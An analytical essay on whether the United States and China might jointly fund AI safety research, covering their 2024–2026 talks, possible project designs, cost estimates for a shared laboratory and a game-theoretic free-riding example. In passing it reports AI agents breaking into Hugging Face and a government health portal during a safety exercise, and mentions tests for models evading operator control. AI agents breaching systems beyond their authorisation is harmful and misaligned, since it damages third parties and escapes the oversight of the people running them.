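# Why the United States and China Might Jointly Pay for AI Safety Research, and What Stands in the Way

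## The idea of a jointly funded project, and what the two governments have agreed

In a joint AI safety project, the United States and China would share the work and results of research on making advanced AI safe. To co-finance it, both governments would commit public money, or staff and equipment of agreed value. In early December 2026, no such project was known to exist, and press accounts of the two governments' meetings mentioned no plan to pay for one. Washington and Beijing had agreed on something smaller, a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. It is an open question whether they could move from there to a shared budget, possibly of billions of dollars, and whether both would have to pay.

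The argument that both governments must pay is that companies in both countries build very capable AI systems, and a failure in one country can do harm in another. A government that makes only its own country's systems safe is therefore still exposed to everyone else's. In the summer of 2026, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on models from the US company OpenAI, which was putting them through a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

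To reduce the danger, developers in both countries need to use good safety methods, but this doesn't by itself require both governments to pay for the research. One could fund it alone and publish the methods, or each could run its own programme and swap findings. The claim that both must pay needs a further argument, about trust or about cost, and that argument may fail. The argument about trust is that a government that has contributed money and scientists has better reason to trust the results than one that receives them from a rival, and will find it easier to press its own companies to adopt them. The argument about cost is that if each government expects the other to pay, the work may never start.

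### The terms of the question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train AI systems on examples and rewards instead of specifying their behaviour line by line, so a system can learn something other than what its developers meant.

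A safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do and what it tends to do. Testers might ask a model for help with a cyberattack. They might also give it a task in a simulated office network where breaking a rule is the quickest way to finish, and count how often it breaks the rule. Compute means the chips and computing time used to train, run and study AI systems. Safety researchers need a good deal of it because they have to run the systems they study. US export controls are meant to keep compute from China.

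Two more terms, public good and free riding, come from economics. Suppose two households share a dark lane. If one puts up a lamp at the bend, both can see where they are walking, and the household that paid cannot switch the light off for its neighbour alone. The lamp is a public good, meaning that once it exists it benefits everyone, whoever paid. A household that uses the lamp but leaves its neighbour to buy it is free riding. If both try this, the lane stays dark, even though each would gladly have paid half. But one household may buy the lamp anyway if it is cheap, or if that household minds the dark much more than the other does.

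Safety research is partly like the lamp, because a published method for catching a deceptive model works as well in China as in the United States. But unlike lamplight, a method can be kept secret by whoever develops it. The two countries, unlike the two households, are also competing for military and economic advantage.

### Talks, hotlines, treaties and inspectors

Several forms of cooperation need no shared research budget. Talks in which officials meet and state their concerns cost the least. There are also "Track Two" meetings, whose participants cannot commit their governments. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) described an informal network of these meetings at think tanks and universities.

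A hotline for warnings would cost money, but each government could pay for its own end, and the line would produce no research. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring the large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for passing a report to the other side, and would probably need technical staff for the job.

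Scientists could carry out joint research without either government promising to limit AI. A treaty limiting AI would require such promises, and an inspection agency would check that states kept them. The agency could well have a joint budget, and its inspectors could use tools from a joint research project. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, proposed steps toward limits and inspections to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that he wanted governments to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then to build systems for verifying each other's commitments.

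### From Geneva to Beijing, May 2024 to May 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. Each delegation described its view of AI's risks. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no funding.

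In November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must control decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, mentioned this precedent two years later. Each leader was in effect speaking about his own arsenal. The agreement needed no budget and included no way to check compliance.

Xi kept the subject open after Donald Trump returned to the White House. When the two met in South Korea in October 2025, Xi named AI as a field where the countries could work together, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, Fortune (2025) reported. His remarks invited cooperation but did not commit either government to it.

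When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first visit by a US president since 2017, he and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the economy and trade, health, agriculture, tourism, people-to-people ties and law enforcement as areas for wider exchange and cooperation, but not AI. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, wrote that the Beijing meeting and the later one in Washington had together produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks, the detailed terms of which came in September.

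### Washington, September 2026

Economic officials laid the groundwork. On Sunday 20 September they discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and said the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, Roytburg reported. The two countries had held talks on AI in Geneva more than two years earlier, so the ministry presumably meant the first since Trump's return.

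Trump sounded reluctant. On the morning of his summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The White House published the American account of the results late on 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarised the AI part as a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with its next meeting by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. China's foreign ministry published a one-page statement on 26 September. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the statement also committed to an incident mechanism and a November dialogue.

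The summit's results included figures for trade. The two sides reaffirmed a plan to cut tariffs on roughly $30 billion worth of goods, and the White House said that China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. Officials were therefore able to publish amounts once they had agreed on them, but neither ABC News nor CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported any sum for AI.

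The two governments gave their new dialogue different names. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. China's foreign ministry called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump said in November that Xi liked the American term, but Chinese accounts of Xi's remarks that month still had him speaking of artificial intelligence.

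This is partly a matter of branding, but it could cause trouble in a contract. The administration applies "superintelligence" to present-day technology, while many researchers reserve the word for a system far more capable than people in nearly every field, and there is no consensus that such a system exists. Two governments that wanted to pay for "SI safety" would have to specify whether they meant ordinary chatbots, frontier models or machines that nobody has built yet.

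Public statements also left open who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count, and what a government should do when it received an alert. EconoTimes cited Christopher LaRoche, who had written in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

Specialists disagreed about how much further the governments could go. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, VOA reported. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution was more hopeful about the long run. She expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could serve as a foundation. A joint fund does not look near on either view, and if McGuire is right, it is out of reach for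 now.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent came closest to discussing joint safety work in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before companies release them, and for making sure that people stay in charge of decisions. He confirmed the plan for a direct alert channel and warned that the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

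An exchange of testing practices would go further than a hotline because it concerns the content of safety work. But each side would be sharing what it had already paid for, so the exchange would need no common budget. The expectation of an exchange also came from the American side. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list pre-release testing among its topics, and that the governments had set no separate date for the November exchange.

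The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected. Xi nonetheless called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on the state news agency Xinhua. Chinese officials recorded in their readout a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, and a decision to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole. The White House had not yet published its own readout when CNA's *Warm embrace,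 fragile truce* appeared.

Americans made the more specific claims afterwards. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that such systems should not be autonomous "for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first rule would cover a single drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Centrum.cz similarly asked whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

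VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding, and China's foreign ministry spoke only of human control in general. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that by 28 November neither government had explained how the rule would work or how anyone would monitor it.

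Also on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Two months earlier he had wanted to leave everything as it was, so his position had changed, at least in what he said. "Guardrails" could mean limits on what companies build, common tests, or very little, but it probably doesn't mean a joint research budget.

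Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit, which the United States hosts at Doral, near Miami, on 14 and 15 December, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*, a Greek report from the Associated Press. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that Washington was cutting back the G20's own agenda and treating the summit as a setting for the two leaders. Their known unfinished business is about trade. AsiaOne listed the final terms of the tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. If they decided to fund something together, a large American share would need money from Congress, and the Democrats won both chambers on 3 November.

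## What the money would buy, and how much it would take

A joint AI safety project could be anything from two national programmes that share findings to a single laboratory building the most powerful models. The cost would range accordingly, from little more than the expense of holding meetings to tens of billions of dollars.

### Four designs

The loosest design leaves each government in charge of its own research. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls it "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did. Officials or scientists would meet to warn each other about new threats and share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading an operator's control. Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for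 International Peace, thinks both sides have something to offer. Technical safety research is more established in the United States, while Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system of compulsory registration and testing.

These exchanges risk capability leakage, where shared safety work also helps the rival build more powerful AI. Sheehan would accept a little leakage. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it.

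Each side would keep what it owned, and neither would have to rely on the other's word. If Chinese officials said they were testing for some danger, Sheehan expects that a serious technical conversation would often show the Americans whether the Chinese had thought hard about the problem. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described in November would fit this design. Sheehan proposes no common budget. The design's weakness is that each side would bring only what it had already chosen to study, so either could leave the most expensive work to the other.

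A common grant fund would deal with that problem directly. Both governments would pay into one account, a panel of scientists from the two countries would choose among proposals, and universities and institutes would do the work. Researchers would normally publish the resulting papers, tests and software, so ownership would matter less than in the other designs. The governments would need to agree on topics and trust the panel, but neither would have to give the other access to its companies' models, and a government that lost confidence could stop paying at the next funding round.

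No prominent plan exists for a joint US-Chinese fund, but Britain has a small national one. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* described a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000 per project. At $1.30 to the pound, $1 billion would pay for about 3,800 grants of the maximum size. It would be hard to find that many good proposals, and none of the winners could afford to study a very large model in depth. Baldi, who writes about computing for academic science, estimates that even shared university centres with budgets of $10 million to $100 million would need at least a hundred times as much computing power to do AI research at scale.

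A laboratory with its own computers could take on larger work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches an "AI Safety Project" modelled on big scientific collaborations such as the physics laboratory CERN and the fusion project ITER. The project would have a large stock of compute, many engineers, and access to advanced models under agreements with the companies that make them. Its researchers would study how to detect dangerous abilities, train models to behave reliably, and deploy them securely. The project would publish its safety findings. Its members could own other inventions jointly or license them cheaply, which would give more countries a reason to join.

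Giving researchers access to the models is the hard part. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A visiting researcher could steal the weights, imitate the model by collecting its answers, or work out how the company built it. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting membership, keeping teams' information separate and matching each researcher's access to their task. Researchers can develop many tests for dangerous abilities by sending questions to a model through an ordinary online interface. Mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's behaviour to its internal parts, requires the weights, but an older model may be good enough. Much of the work could therefore use models that are no longer secret or whose weights have been published, which helps the case for a US-China version.

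Ho and colleagues also worried that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies building the dangerous systems. Joint appointments might help. Ho and colleagues left open whether a separate laboratory would be the best way to do the research.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, go much further. They would merge a leading laboratory from each country, say OpenAI and China's DeepSeek, and have both governments put their AI investment into the merged laboratory. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one. The two countries would split the compute for running AI models roughly equally, since a copy of the best model is of little use to a country that can't run it.

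Goldstein and Salib argue that if the joint laboratory always had the best model, both countries would know they were at the frontier. If the two governments only promised to share their best models, either could keep a better one hidden. But with a joint laboratory, each government would have to be sure that the other wasn't building something better with people and chips it had held back, and the reward for cheating would be enormous. So this design needs either more trust than the other three or very intrusive inspection.

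Safety is also only part of the joint laboratory's purpose. Goldstein and Salib expect the laboratory to be more careful because neither country would fear falling behind. They may be right, but most of the money would still go toward making AI more capable, so it would be misleading to count the whole cost as safety spending.

### One label, several projects

People often call such proposals a "CERN for AI". According to Chatham House, European governments founded the original CERN in 1954 to do fundamental research on a scale no country could manage alone. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) traces the AI version to Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist who suggested it at a 2017 summit in Geneva.

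The phrase now covers projects with little in common. Ho and colleagues used it for a laboratory that would make other people's models safer. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, uses it for a civilian project that would pool the resources of many countries and companies and eventually lead the world in AI capability. He would begin with secure chips and data centres, because thieves would otherwise take whatever the project made. The project would then do safety research before building systems far beyond human intelligence. He isn't sure he wants to keep using the term, because so many choices remain open, including who would belong and whether private developers would keep operating alongside the project.

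In Brussels, "CERN for AI" has more to do with industrial policy. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI. Its first members would be EU and associated states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, but not the United States or China. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has also compared a plan for AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, to CERN. The plan includes a €20 billion fund, but according to The Good Lobby (2026), the first gigafactory was still a work in progress in August.

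Some critics think these plans resemble CERN less than their name implies. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* cites a list of what made CERN succeed, drawn up by a confederation of European AI laboratories. The list includes a founding treaty, purely public money, independence from industry and from any one country, and decades of funding. A project with only two members would struggle to be independent of any one country, since either member could wreck it by leaving.

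Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, also doubts that a CERN for AI would work. He argues that CERN grew out of unusual historical conditions and that AI research, unlike particle physics, goes on in many places at once. He prefers a body like the UN's climate panel, where experts would meet at fixed intervals to agree on what is known about AI's risks. Such a panel would cost far less than a laboratory, but it would mostly review research that others had paid for.

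A "CERN for AI" could mean a shared safety laboratory or a shared frontier laboratory, so a leader who endorses the idea has not said which one to fund. The safety laboratory might cost the United States and China a few billion dollars. The frontier laboratory would cost at least ten times as much and would give each country the other's best technology.

### Are inspectors more urgent?

Another objection applies to all four designs. If AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years, the most urgent need may be rules and people who can check that companies keep them. A new laboratory would take years to build, and it couldn't make any company use its findings. On this view, enforcement and political will are what's missing, and more research would let governments feel they were acting while the danger grew.

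*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out the rival approach, a treaty that would stop states from racing to build AI far beyond human ability. The paper acknowledges that states would give up some useful AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that verification (checking whether each side kept its promises) could leak sensitive information. It doesn't assume that governments would adopt the treaty immediately, and it includes a staged path towards it.

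The Future of Life Institute (2024) published a plan for governments to create both an inspection agency and a CERN for AI, which would reinforce each other. Only countries that accepted verifiable rules on compute could build up large stocks of chips, and the most demanding training runs would take place in one shared facility under the agency's supervision.

Inspectors also need better methods. According to Brundage, the central difficulty is letting sceptical outsiders verify that a system is safe without exposing it to theft. A joint laboratory could research this problem. Frazier points out that for decades lawmakers wrote car safety rules in response to accident reports that often lacked basic facts about the cause, until crash tests gave them better evidence. He wants research on AI's risks to come before regulation, so that rules don't simply respond to the last accident.

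The objection is strongest against the joint frontier laboratory, which would spend years and a lot of money making AI more capable. It is weaker against a safety laboratory that made verification tools an early priority. But if the danger is as close as some critics fear, even that laboratory could open too late, and governments would have to start inspecting with imperfect tools.

### Two budgets for a safety laboratory

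The most useful published costing is the International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report from the Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations. It put a European laboratory at €31.5 billion over three years. The largest item was €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", at €65,000 each. Wiring to connect them would cost another €5 billion, and buildings, cooling and power equipment €6.5 billion. The report allowed €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year, €1 billion for operations and €1.5 billion for energy. (Its stated assumptions about electricity come to nearer €0.9 billion, a small difference in a total of this size.)

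Those prices allow a rough estimate for a safety laboratory that studies frontier models but doesn't build them. Divided among the superchips, the hardware and buildings cost €122,500 each, or about $135,000 at $1.10 to the euro. Each member of staff costs $550,000 a year. Over five years, a smaller and a larger laboratory might look like this:

| Item | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
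| Researchers, engineers and other staff | $550 million (200 people) | $1,650 million (600 people) |
| Superchips, wiring and buildings | $270 million (2,000 superchips) | $2,025 million (15,000 superchips) |
| Electricity, maintenance and administration | $34 million | $257 million |
| Extra security | $54 million | $405 million |
| Access to companies' models | $50 million | $400 million |
| Reserve | $42 million | $263 million |
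| **Total** | **$1,000 million** | **$5,000 million** |

Both versions assume that the laboratory is fully staffed from the first day, and that it buys its chips once and runs them for all five years. The power and maintenance assumptions come from the European report. Each superchip draws 2.35 kilowatts, which is the report's total power divided by its number of superchips, and is busy 80 percent of the time. Cooling and other overheads add a quarter to power use, and electricity costs 7 euro cents, or 7.7 US cents, per kilowatt-hour. Annual maintenance and administration come to 1.36 percent of the cost of the hardware and buildings.

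The budget figures for security and model access are guesses. Security adds 20 percent to the cost of the hardware and buildings, for vetted staff, guarded rooms and isolated networks. For model access, the smaller laboratory spends $10 million a year on ordinary paid use of companies' systems and otherwise relies on models with published weights. The larger one spends $80 million a year, enough to also compensate companies for lending engineers and setting up secure rooms where researchers could examine private weights. Companies might refuse at any price, or a government might persuade them to provide access free as an in-kind contribution, meaning a share provided as equipment, staff or computing time instead of cash.

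The reserve is the difference between the listed costs and the round total, about 4 or 5 percent, which is small for a construction project. The sums also don't account for inflation, and they depend on the laboratory being able to buy the chips legally. US export controls would make that difficult at a site in China.

The cost of the smaller version depends most on pay. Halving the average salary would cut the total by $275 million, while matching the best offers from AI companies could raise it considerably. In the larger version, the main uncertainty is hardware. If installed compute cost 50% more, the total would rise by about $1.3 billion, including the resulting increases in security and maintenance costs. Five years is also a long life for an AI chip, and replacing the superchips once at the same price would add about $1.1 billion. The prices date from 2024, and newer chips may do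 more work per dollar, but the models that safety researchers need to study have also grown.

The $5 billion laboratory would have 15,000 superchips, 7.5 percent as many as the European plan, and the smaller laboratory would have 1 percent as many. The International Center for Future Generations estimated that 40,000 superchips on one campus could train a model to match those the leading companies were developing in 2024. The $5 billion laboratory would have fallen well short of that even then, but it could run and modify large models and study how they work, which is most of what a safety laboratory needs to do.

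A joint frontier laboratory would have to be much bigger. The European estimate, made in 2024, is about $35 billion over three years for a laboratory that could compete with the leading companies by 2026. Petropoulos and colleagues kept the estimate at €30 billion to €35 billion in 2025, and other European proposals ranged from €25 billion to €110 billion. So a few billion dollars is a sensible sum for a shared safety laboratory but far too little for the merged laboratory that Goldstein and Salib want.

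### What governments, donors and companies spend

The British government's AI Security Institute studies the risks of advanced AI. DSIT, the science and technology ministry, has allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million ($78 million at $1.30 to the pound) for each of the next four financial years. The smaller joint laboratory would spend about two and a half times as much each year as the British institute, and the larger one nearly thirteen times as much.

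The American and Chinese bodies are harder to compare with it. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes China's counterpart, the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, as a loose coalition whose members include universities and agencies with direct government ties. Money for Chinese safety research can pass through any of those members, so a budget for the network would miss much of it.

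American lawmakers have proposed larger sums for advancing AI than for making it safe. In May 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation. The group was far less specific about research into risks, as Frazier complained, and urged companies to do their own detailed testing.

The best-known proposal for safety's share of AI research and development spending came in October 2023, when Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists from China and the West called for a third. A third of the senators' $32 billion a year would be more than $10 billion. The larger joint laboratory would spend less than half that amount over five years in total.

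Private foundations pay for most of the American side of unofficial contact with China on AI safety. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of talks since 2019 with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, and have produced a shared glossary of AI terms. China Focus lists Open Philanthropy among the donors to such work but gives no amounts. The Brookings and Tsinghua delegations have nearly 40 experts between them, so their meetings probably cost at most a few million dollars a year, a small fraction of what even a modest laboratory would need.

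Companies spend far more. In January 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company would spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year, Petropoulos and colleagues report. At that rate, Microsoft would spend the larger laboratory's five-year budget in a little over three weeks. The figure is nearly two years old and covers only one company, but it shows that a joint laboratory could not outbid the industry for staff or chips. Nor could the laboratory simply buy access to the newest models. Companies would have to agree to give researchers access, or governments would have to require it.

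### Which costs need a government

A foundation could pay for talks, translation and a modest grant fund. A very rich one could also cover the smaller laboratory's staff, at $110 million a year. Private money doesn't stop when relations between the governments worsen. The Brookings-Tsinghua talks, for example, continued through a trade war and two changes of US president. But according to China Focus, their results have no regular route into American policy. Even the glossary doesn't feed into the work of the US standards agency.

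Larger sums would probably have to come from governments. Frazier notes that research on risks generally relies on government funds because it offers investors little return. He also thinks national bodies lack the money, expertise and independence for the job, and favours an international body. His argument doesn't show that both Washington and Beijing must contribute. Either could afford the $1 billion laboratory on its own, and probably the $5 billion one.

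Permissions and protection are harder to secure without both governments. No foundation can license chip exports, clear a Chinese engineer to enter an American data centre, or order a company to open its models to researchers. Nor can a foundation provide the necessary security. The International Center for Future Generations advised strong protection from the start for any multi-billion-euro laboratory, and more as the work grew in value. It uses a scale from the research organisation RAND that rises from attackers with $1,000 to spend to state operations with budgets of $1 billion.

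A US-China laboratory would face an unusual form of this problem, because the two states best able to steal from it would be its own members. Brundage suggests that if the US government played a central part in such a project, the National Security Agency, its electronic spying service, might regularly test the defences. China would be very unlikely to accept that unless one of its own agencies could do the same, and each government would then be letting the other's hackers practise breaking into a laboratory it had helped to fund.

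## Why each government might pay, and why it might leave the bill to the other

Either government could afford a safety laboratory on its own. Whether it would pay for one, and whether it would need the other's money, depends on what it gains from the research and what it expects the other government to do.

Both governments have a selfish reason to want the research. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, sorts AI failures by whether they cross borders. If a self-driving car malfunctions in Shenzhen, the damage is local and Chinese regulators can deal with it, but a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks endangers people everywhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, concludes that even competitors gain from working together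 on some safety research.

Published safety research is close to a public good, so either government may want it but try to free ride on the other's spending. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, distinguish the inputs to safety research from its results. Chips, money and skilled people are scarce, and whoever has them can withhold them, but the resulting knowledge tends to spread even if its owner restricts it for a while.

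### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody knows the true risk or how well research would reduce it. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that would cost the United States $30 trillion and China $20 trillion, roughly a year's output for each. This is the risk that remains after whatever research companies and other governments would do anyway. Suppose also that further spending lowers it according to the formula

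p(G) = p0 · e^(−G/k)

Here G is the two governments' total spending, p0 is the starting risk of 0.1 percent, e is about 2.718, and k is $2 billion. Each $2 billion removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk, so the first dollars reduce risk more than later ones. The effect is the same whichever government spends the money.

If nobody pays, the expected loss (the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by its cost) is $30 billion for the United States and $20 billion for China. The first dollar of research lowers the American expected loss by $15 and the Chinese one by $10. These savings shrink as spending grows, and a government that counts only its own losses will want to stop when one more dollar saves it exactly one dollar. For a country that would lose L in a catastrophe, that happens when total spending reaches

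G = k · ln(p0 · L/k)

The United States would want to spend 2 × ln 15, or $5.42 billion, and China would want to spend 2 × ln 10, or $4.61 billion. If the two governments counted their losses together, they would want to spend 2 × ln 25, or $6.44 billion.

Now suppose that neither government can commit in advance. The United States wants total spending of $5.42 billion and will make up any shortfall. If China pays $1 billion, the United States pays $1 billion less and the total stays the same, so China has saved American taxpayers money without buying any extra safety. China therefore pays nothing, and the United States pays the full $5.42 billion.

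In the table, each country's cost is its payment plus its remaining expected loss.

| Who pays | Total spending | Remaining risk | US cost | China's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 1 in 1,000 | $30.00 billion | $20.00 billion |
| The US alone | $5.42 billion | 1 in 15,000 | $7.42 billion | $1.33 billion |
| China alone | $4.61 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $3.00 billion | $6.61 billion |
| Both, in equal shares | $6.44 billion | 1 in 25,000 | $4.42 billion | $4.02 billion |

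An equal split would save the United States $3.00 billion compared with paying alone, but it would cost China $2.69 billion more than letting the United States pay. Together they would be only $0.31 billion better off. In this example, co-financing makes the world a little safer, but its main effect is to shift part of the cost from the United States to China.

China shares the bill only if the United States can credibly refuse to pay alone. If China believed the refusal, its alternatives to sharing would be to pay for everything itself, at a cost of $6.61 billion, or to live with the full risk, so an equal share would look cheap. But the refusal is hard to believe, because if China held out, the United States could reduce its expected loss of $30 billion to a total cost of $7.42 billion by paying alone.

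The one exception is a very unequal split. China could offer between $0.22 billion and $0.53 billion, only 3 to 8 percent of the total, on condition that total spending rose to $6.44 billion. Both countries would then be better off than if the United States paid alone, and no threat would be necessary.

The outcome also depends on who decides first. The economist Hal Varian studied a very similar problem, in which several people maintain a computer system they all rely on. *System Reliability and Free Riding* finds that when only their total effort matters, the person with the most to gain per dollar of effort does all the work. But if that person can go first and visibly do nothing, the others may have to take over. In the example, a final American decision to pay nothing would lead China to spend $4.61 billion. The American cost would fall to $3.00 billion, but the world would be less safe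 than if the United States had paid.

Governments set budgets every year, so a refusal to pay is seldom final. Congress might make an American refusal more believable. If its members would not vote for a project that China got for free, a president could truthfully tell Xi that the United States would pay only if China did. This limit on the president's power would help him in the negotiation, but if China still refused, there would be no research.

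### Allies, walls and asteroids

The idea that the larger partner pays too much goes back to work on NATO. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked why the United States paid so much of the cost of defending Western Europe when the Europeans lived closer to the danger. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, protected by the same armed forces. Big Atlantis values the protection more. Once Big Atlantis has bought as much as it wants, Little Atlantis already has more than it would have bought alone, so it buys none.

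The theory also predicts that allies will spend too little on defence overall, because each ignores what its spending is worth to the other. They would spend the right amount if they shared the cost of each additional unit in proportion to what each gained from it. In the AI example, the United States would then pay 60 cents of every dollar and China 40, and both would want to spend $6.44 billion in total. Under an equal split, the United States would want a total of $6.80 billion and China $5.99 billion.

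Olson and Zeckhauser checked their theory against the defence budgets of the 14 NATO members with armed forces in 1964. The United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence, West Germany 5.5 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Larger economies tended to spend a larger share, though the correlation was moderate, at 0.49. Portugal, one of the smallest members, was a conspicuous exception at 7.7 percent.

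Portugal's army was also fighting an independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with NATO. Olson and Zeckhauser used this case to illustrate how private benefits reduce free riding, since a country will pay more towards a common good if it also gets something of its own from the spending. Chinese spending on AI safety could bring private benefits too. It would train Chinese engineers and might help the government control AI at home. In the example, if each dollar China spent brought it more than 33 cents of private benefits, China would want more research than the United States did and would replace it as the one paying for all of it.

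The result that one side pays everything and the other nothing is unrealistic, because it assumes a government can find its fifth billion as easily as its first. Olson and Zeckhauser found that the burden is less lopsided when a country's other spending needs are included, though the larger ally still pays more than its share. They also found a case in which allies don't cut back at all. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces grew, probably because people in great danger want all the defence they can get. A very serious AI accident might have a similar effect on both governments.

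The comparison with NATO is limited because NATO's members wanted one another to be strong, whereas China and the United States are rivals, and either may see the other's gain as its own loss.

Olson and Zeckhauser added the allies' contributions together, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods don't work that way. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets, while with a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. Varian illustrates the difference with a city's defences. If the builders all strengthen one wall, their efforts add up. If the wall varies in height and attackers come over the lowest part, the defence is a weakest-link good. If there are several walls and only the tallest matters, it is a best-shot good.

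Hirshleifer concluded that a shortage of the public good is less severe in weakest-link cases and more severe in best-shot cases. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this idea in experiments where people contributed one after another, and the results strongly supported it. Unlike governments, the subjects didn't have to persuade parliaments or worry about rivals.

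The economist Scott Barrett applied similar distinctions to problems between states. Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a talk based on his work, covered asteroids, polio and climate change. One country with capable rockets could deflect an asteroid for everybody. Polio can return from any country that fails to eliminate it, while the climate depends on what all the large emitters do together.

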